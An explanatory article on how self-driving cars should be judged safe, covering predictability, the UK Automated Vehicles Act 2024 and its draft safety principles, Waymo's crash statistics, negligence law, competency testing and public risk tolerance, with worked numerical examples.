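Pedestrians judge what a car will do largely from how it moves. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a review of earlier research, reports that people felt comfortable and started crossing quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly. Harsh braking made them avoid the car. A car that approached slowly while yielding could be harder to understand, which is a problem for planners that creep forward to see round an obstacle. Motional's rulebook included a rule that a car must slow enough to acknowledge a pedestrian in its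 path, even when it keeps a safe distance. External displays can help, but people understood flashing headlights better than unfamiliar light bands. People who trust a display too much may also pay less attention to the car's movement.

Crosato and colleagues also warn that cautious but unnecessary stops at junctions might cause rear-end crashes. For example, say a driver is 15 metres behind a driverless car, both cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), and both can brake at 6 m/s². If the driverless car brakes to a stop and the driver reacts within 1 second, the second car stops at least 1.6 metres behind the first. If the driver is surprised and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car hits the stationary driverless car at 7.8 m/s (28 km/h). The driver was following too closely and would probably be blamed, but a more predictable driverless car would have avoided the crash.

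If rear-end strikes made up a large share of driverless cars' crashes, that would not prove that the cars stop unpredictably, because the share also rises when they prevent other crashes. The number of rear-end strikes per mile is far more informative. Suppose human-driven cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them another vehicle hits them from behind. Driverless cars that prevent 60 of the other 70 would have 40 crashes over the same distance, and 75% would be rear-end strikes, though these would be no more frequent than before. If needless stops then caused ten more rear-end strikes, the share would rise only to 80%, while the number of strikes would grow by a third.

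Even the rate can mislead, because robotaxis may work in denser traffic than the average car and their operators may report small bumps that human drivers would ignore. The best comparison would use human-driven cars on the same streets, count only crashes above a set severity, and check whether each struck car had a visible reason to brake.

More assertive driving could reduce unexpected stops, but it can surprise people who had learned that Waymo's cars always gave way at four-way stops. Suppose that when a local driver and a Waymo arrive at the same time, half of drivers always go first because they still expect the Waymo to give way, while the Waymo now goes first half the time. Both cars will then set off together in a quarter of these ties. Visitors may find the new behaviour easier to predict, because it is closer to what human drivers do. Waymo could help residents by announcing such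 changes or introducing them gradually.

### The reasons behind a preference

Ratings record which drive people preferred but not why, so they give little guidance in a new situation. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, makes a similar objection to imitating human behaviour. It builds on the philosophical idea of meaningful human control, which requires that the car's behaviour track the relevant reasons of the people involved and that responsibility for the outcome be traceable to a person.

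Suryana drew those reasons from interviews with specialists in automated driving and turned them into a form that software can use. A supervising layer, working alongside an existing planner, scores trajectories against the reasons of each person affected and then balances the results. The balancing method can change which trajectory is preferred. With invented scores from 0 to 1, squeezing past a cyclist might rate 0.2 for the cyclist and 1 each for the passenger and the driver behind, while staying back rates 1 for the cyclist and 0.5 for the other two. Squeezing past has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.67, but staying back is better if the car should put whoever fares worst first, because its lowest score is 0.5 rather than 0.2.

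Suryana also used a driving simulator to test whether meaningful human control can be measured. Data on driving behaviour partly captured the first condition in specific encounters but could not establish the second. In the propositions, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

People's reasons for a preference can show where it stops applying. If they accept crossing the centre line because they can see that the oncoming lane is empty, they would not accept it at a blind bend. A rulebook that ranks clearance above lane-keeping would still have the car cross the line there, unless its collision rule allowed for vehicles the car can't see. Specialists' reasons are only a start, because a cyclist who rides the road every day may have others.

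## The British legal standard of a careful and competent driver

British courts have long judged human drivers against an imaginary competent and careful driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving below that standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a similar standard for software.

Before anyone can use a car as an automated vehicle under the Act, the Transport Secretary must decide that it passes the "self-driving test". Its makers must intend it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally". A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would fail the test because the driver has to watch the road. A Waymo could pass because its remote assistance staff answer questions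 instead of standing ready to brake. A car can also pass for some places and conditions but not others.

The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Both definitions depend largely on what counts as acceptable, so the Transport Secretary must prepare a Statement of Safety Principles and pay particular regard to it when judging safety. The Statement's two aims under the Act are that the cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads should be safer with them than without them.

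Meeting the first aim doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose careful drivers have half as many crashes per mile as the average driver, and self-driving cars match them. If the cars replace 10 of every 100 miles that people drive, crashes fall by 5%. But people may also switch from trains and buses to cheap self-driving rides. If the cars drive 20 miles for every 10 miles of human driving they replace, there are as many crashes as before.

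### Who answers for the car

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for making sure that the car still passes the test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the car, the government can also license operators, who must detect and deal with problems on the way. In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Under the British scheme, the operator would have to deal with such a problem, even if the driving software was faultless.

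A "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in the car and may have to take over. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* largely protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The protection can continue after they take over, if the offence results from something the car had already done. They lose it if their own driving then falls below the standard of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". For example, someone who takes over when the car is already on the wrong side of the road is not to blame for being there, but has to get back sensibly.

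Injured people do not have to settle any of this before they receive compensation. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2024 Act is stricter once a car is on the road. A car needs only a low risk of breaking traffic law to be authorised, but a single infraction afterwards lets the minister vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A fleet that drove two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, would average two infractions a week even if it committed only one every million miles. No minister is likely to suspend a fleet that often, so in practice the power is discretionary, and companies have little idea how many infractions are too many.

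### The draft Statement in late 2026

No car can receive authorisation until both Houses of Parliament have approved the Statement. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), with comments due by 9 September (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and the Statement was still a draft two days later (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). The government's target for putting the whole Act into effect was the second half of 2027, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Lightwood, *Driverless Vehicles*, 2025). Driverless passenger services could begin earlier under a separate permit scheme, for which the government put regulations before Parliament in April (UK Parliament, 2026).

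The draft sets the minimum standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allowed a higher one. In an earlier government's consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding more than international rules do would delay cars that could save lives. The argument about delay is reasonable, but it is weaker against a standard that a company says it already meets, such as NIEON, Waymo's model of a driver who never looks away.

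Under the ten draft principles, self-driving cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. They should also improve safety for everyone, take care around vulnerable people, respond to the emergency services, stay within their design limits and suit the territory where they drive. Behaving predictably means signalling clearly and acting in ways other road users understand, so the draft makes other people's expectations part of safety.

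The draft doesn't rank its principles, as a rulebook does. British law does ease one familiar conflict, because the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A car behind a stopped van could therefore get past without breaking the law, but it would first have to decide whether a road it can only partly see counts as clear.

The United Nations uses almost the same words in its draft regulation on automated driving systems, which calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation relies more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, without presuming that any one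 approach is better (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). A British proposal of May 2026 named comparison with a reference driver and assessment of behaviour as two approaches (GlobalAutoRegs). A UN forum approved the regulation in June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month. But it is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

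### Judging a fleet by its crash rate

A company could try to use statistics to show that its cars meet the British standard. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It counts all injury crashes, whoever caused them. In its published method, Waymo calculates the human rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas it serves. It then adjusts that rate for where its cars drive within those areas and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

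The last adjustment raises the human rate by half, because US government researchers estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Without it, Waymo's rate would be 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.27 of the human rate, a reduction of 73%. The adjustment is fair because Waymo has to report minor crashes that two private drivers might settle between themselves, but it depends on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported.

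Independent evidence is scarcer. The department cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Claims are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on police reports. However, Waymo supplied the data, and its staff wrote the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

The bigger difficulty for British purposes is that Waymo's human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The department points out that careful and competent drivers are better than average. An American average also fails both conditions in the department's tenth principle, which is that comparisons with humans should use similar places and drivers who represent sober, attentive, law-abiding people in Great Britain.

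Waymo would probably still do well compared with careful drivers. If careful drivers had 40% of the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate, at 18% of the average, would be less than half of theirs. Waymo would fall behind only if careful drivers had under 18% of the average rate. That seems unlikely, because even a perfect driver gets hit by other people.

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If self-driving cars cut that by 82%, there would be one death about every 460 million miles. After k deaths, the margin of error on the cars' death rate is roughly 2/√k of the rate itself, so 16 deaths would establish it to within half and 100 deaths to within a fifth. Different claims then need very different distances:

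| Claim | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody has died | 250 million |
| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if one or two people have died | 600 million |
| 82% fewer deaths, give or take 9 percentage points | 7 billion |
| 82% fewer deaths, give or take 4 percentage points | 46 billion |

Waymo has driven further than the first distance, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. At two million miles a week, 7 billion miles would take almost 70 years. The fleet has grown since then, but Waymo would still replace the software many times before finishing, so the result would describe a mixture of old versions. Britain has only about five road deaths per billion miles, so each distance would have to be more than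 twice as long there.

The department rejected a numerical target for similar reasons. British trials will be too small to produce significant results, and crash statistics become available only after a car has been authorised.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance, including two children outside schools, and self-driving cars would injure 18 over the same distance, including four such children. Total injuries would fall by 82%, but the risk to children outside schools would double. The sixth principle is meant to prevent this by ruling out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.

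### Judging what the car did each time

A driver with a clean thirty-year record is still liable for hitting someone after running a red light. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, want the law to treat software the same way. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose a legal category of "computer driver", with the same duty of care to other people as a human driver. If a computer driver negligently caused harm, the manufacturer would be responsible.

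This would make it much easier to bring a claim. Someone who sues over a defective product may have to hire experts to find the fault in the software and show that a better design was possible. Under the proposal, the victim would only have to show that a careful person wouldn't have driven the way the car did. The Cruise case would be simple, because no careful driver who had just hit a pedestrian would set off again without finding out where she was.

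The Santa Monica collision is harder to judge, because the question is whether a careful driver would have passed the queue at 17 mph. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Slowing to 10 mph would have delayed the car by less than three seconds. If an hour's delay is valued at £10 and a child's life at £2 million, both invented figures, three seconds are worth about 0.8 pence. Slowing down is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one death in about 240 million passes. It might well do so outside a school at drop-off time, but not beside a single parked van on an empty street. Courts rarely calculate like this, and nobody knows P for a particular queue, so a court would probably rely on what careful drivers do.

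If self-driving cars were safer than people overall, manufacturers would have to pay damages less often than human drivers do, though they could still object to paying at all. If human drivers negligently cause 100 crashes over some distance and self-driving cars cause 20, the victims of 80 fewer crashes need compensation. The main difference from human drivers is that one company would face all 20 claims, and juries may award more against a large company than against an individual.

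A human standard could also be too lenient on a machine. A person might be excused for missing a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, when lidar would have detected her easily. British criminal law partly addresses this, because a court deciding whether someone drove carelessly considers what the driver knew as well as what a careful driver would have known. Uber's car in Tempe had detected something 5.6 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. A court would have to decide whether a machine "knows" what its sensors have detected if its software then discards the data.

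The proposal also does little about dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Waymo reported no injuries when its cars entered closed freeway lanes, so there was no victim to bring a claim. And courts decide cases one at a time, after the harm, which gives engineers little to test against before release. A duty of care could therefore support a regulator but not replace one.

### Testing every skill

One serious fault is enough to fail the British driving test, so a learner who drives well for half an hour and then goes through a red light fails. The department is moving towards this kind of assessment for automated vehicles. The agency that runs driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' framework into behavioural competencies for these vehicles, initially for pilot services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding version for automated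 lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

Researchers at Waymo have also looked beyond crash rates. *Being Good (at Driving)* (2025), by Laura Fraade-Blanar, Francesca Favarò and colleagues, describes good driving in terms of what people expect of human and automated drivers. A car can fail to meet those expectations without hitting anything, for instance by blocking a street during a power cut.

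If every skill has a minimum, Waymo's low crash rate can't make up for mishandling police hand signals or trying to pass a traffic break. Banning the cars over such a weakness could increase injuries. Suppose the cars injure 18 people where human drivers would injure 100, and one of the 18 is hurt because a car misunderstood a police officer. A ban would then lead to 82 more injuries. But the Act lets the minister limit a car's authorisation to certain places and circumstances, so the minister could bar a car from motorways if it handles them poorly, and still allow it elsewhere. California did much the same with Waymo's cars.

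The driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume many abilities that they don't test. Someone who handles roundabouts and parked cars sensibly will almost certainly know not to drive into a flood. Waymo's software had driven well over 100 million miles when one of its cars detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Examiners have to test software for many things that they would take for granted in a person.

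A car must succeed about 300 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it handles one situation correctly at least 99% of the time. Testing 200 situations this way would take about 60,000 trials, most of which would have to be in simulation. Requiring a car to pass every assessment can also reject good cars. If each of the 200 assessments has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a car that deserves to pass, the chance of passing them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Examiners would need to repeat failed tests and distinguish dangerous faults from clumsy ones, as they do for learners.

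A car's competence can also decline after authorisation. According to Salisbury, the Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, objects that the draft sets no requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the cars. A car that passed every test could become dangerous if a technician refitted a camera at the wrong angle.

### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

The department commissioned six workshops in three places on public views of the proposed standard. Participants gave it moderate support, and more when they understood that careful and competent drivers are better than average. Many found the phrase ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics, and one suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), DG Cities was one of the organisations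 that carried out the research. A separate DG Cities survey found that making the cars safer than a careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support.

In surveys that quantify risk, people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human-driven ones. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving cars and others for human-driven ones. For as many people to tolerate them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars. Half of the respondents wanted traffic risk to be about a hundred times lower than it was.

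Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as the average driver, which would satisfy the first demand but not the second. A car that only matched careful and competent drivers might satisfy neither, because if those drivers have half the average crash rate, it would be only twice as safe as average.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the causes in three studies with 4,566 participants, published as *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021). They found two: people tend to distrust decisions made by algorithms, and most believe they drive better than average. Both attitudes proved hard to change. In *Safer Than the Average Human Driver (Who Is Less Safe Than Me)?* (2019), Michael Nees also found this belief in above-average driving in an online sample of American drivers. Most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed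 themselves to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow it on public roads.

Overconfidence can turn a modest request into an extreme one. Suppose a driver thinks she has half the average crash rate and wants a car twice as safe as she is. She is asking for a car four times as safe as average, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found. If she is an average driver, a car twice as safe as average would already halve her risk.

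Some people are right to make this demand, though. A sober, attentive driver is safer than average, so switching to a car that only matched the average would increase her risk. These studies also date from before most people could ride in a driverless car, and what people say they require may differ from what they accept once a cheap ride is available.

DG Cities found that telling people about the cars' safety features won more support than telling them about human error. Overconfidence may explain that too, because people who hear about bad drivers tend to think of other people rather than themselves.
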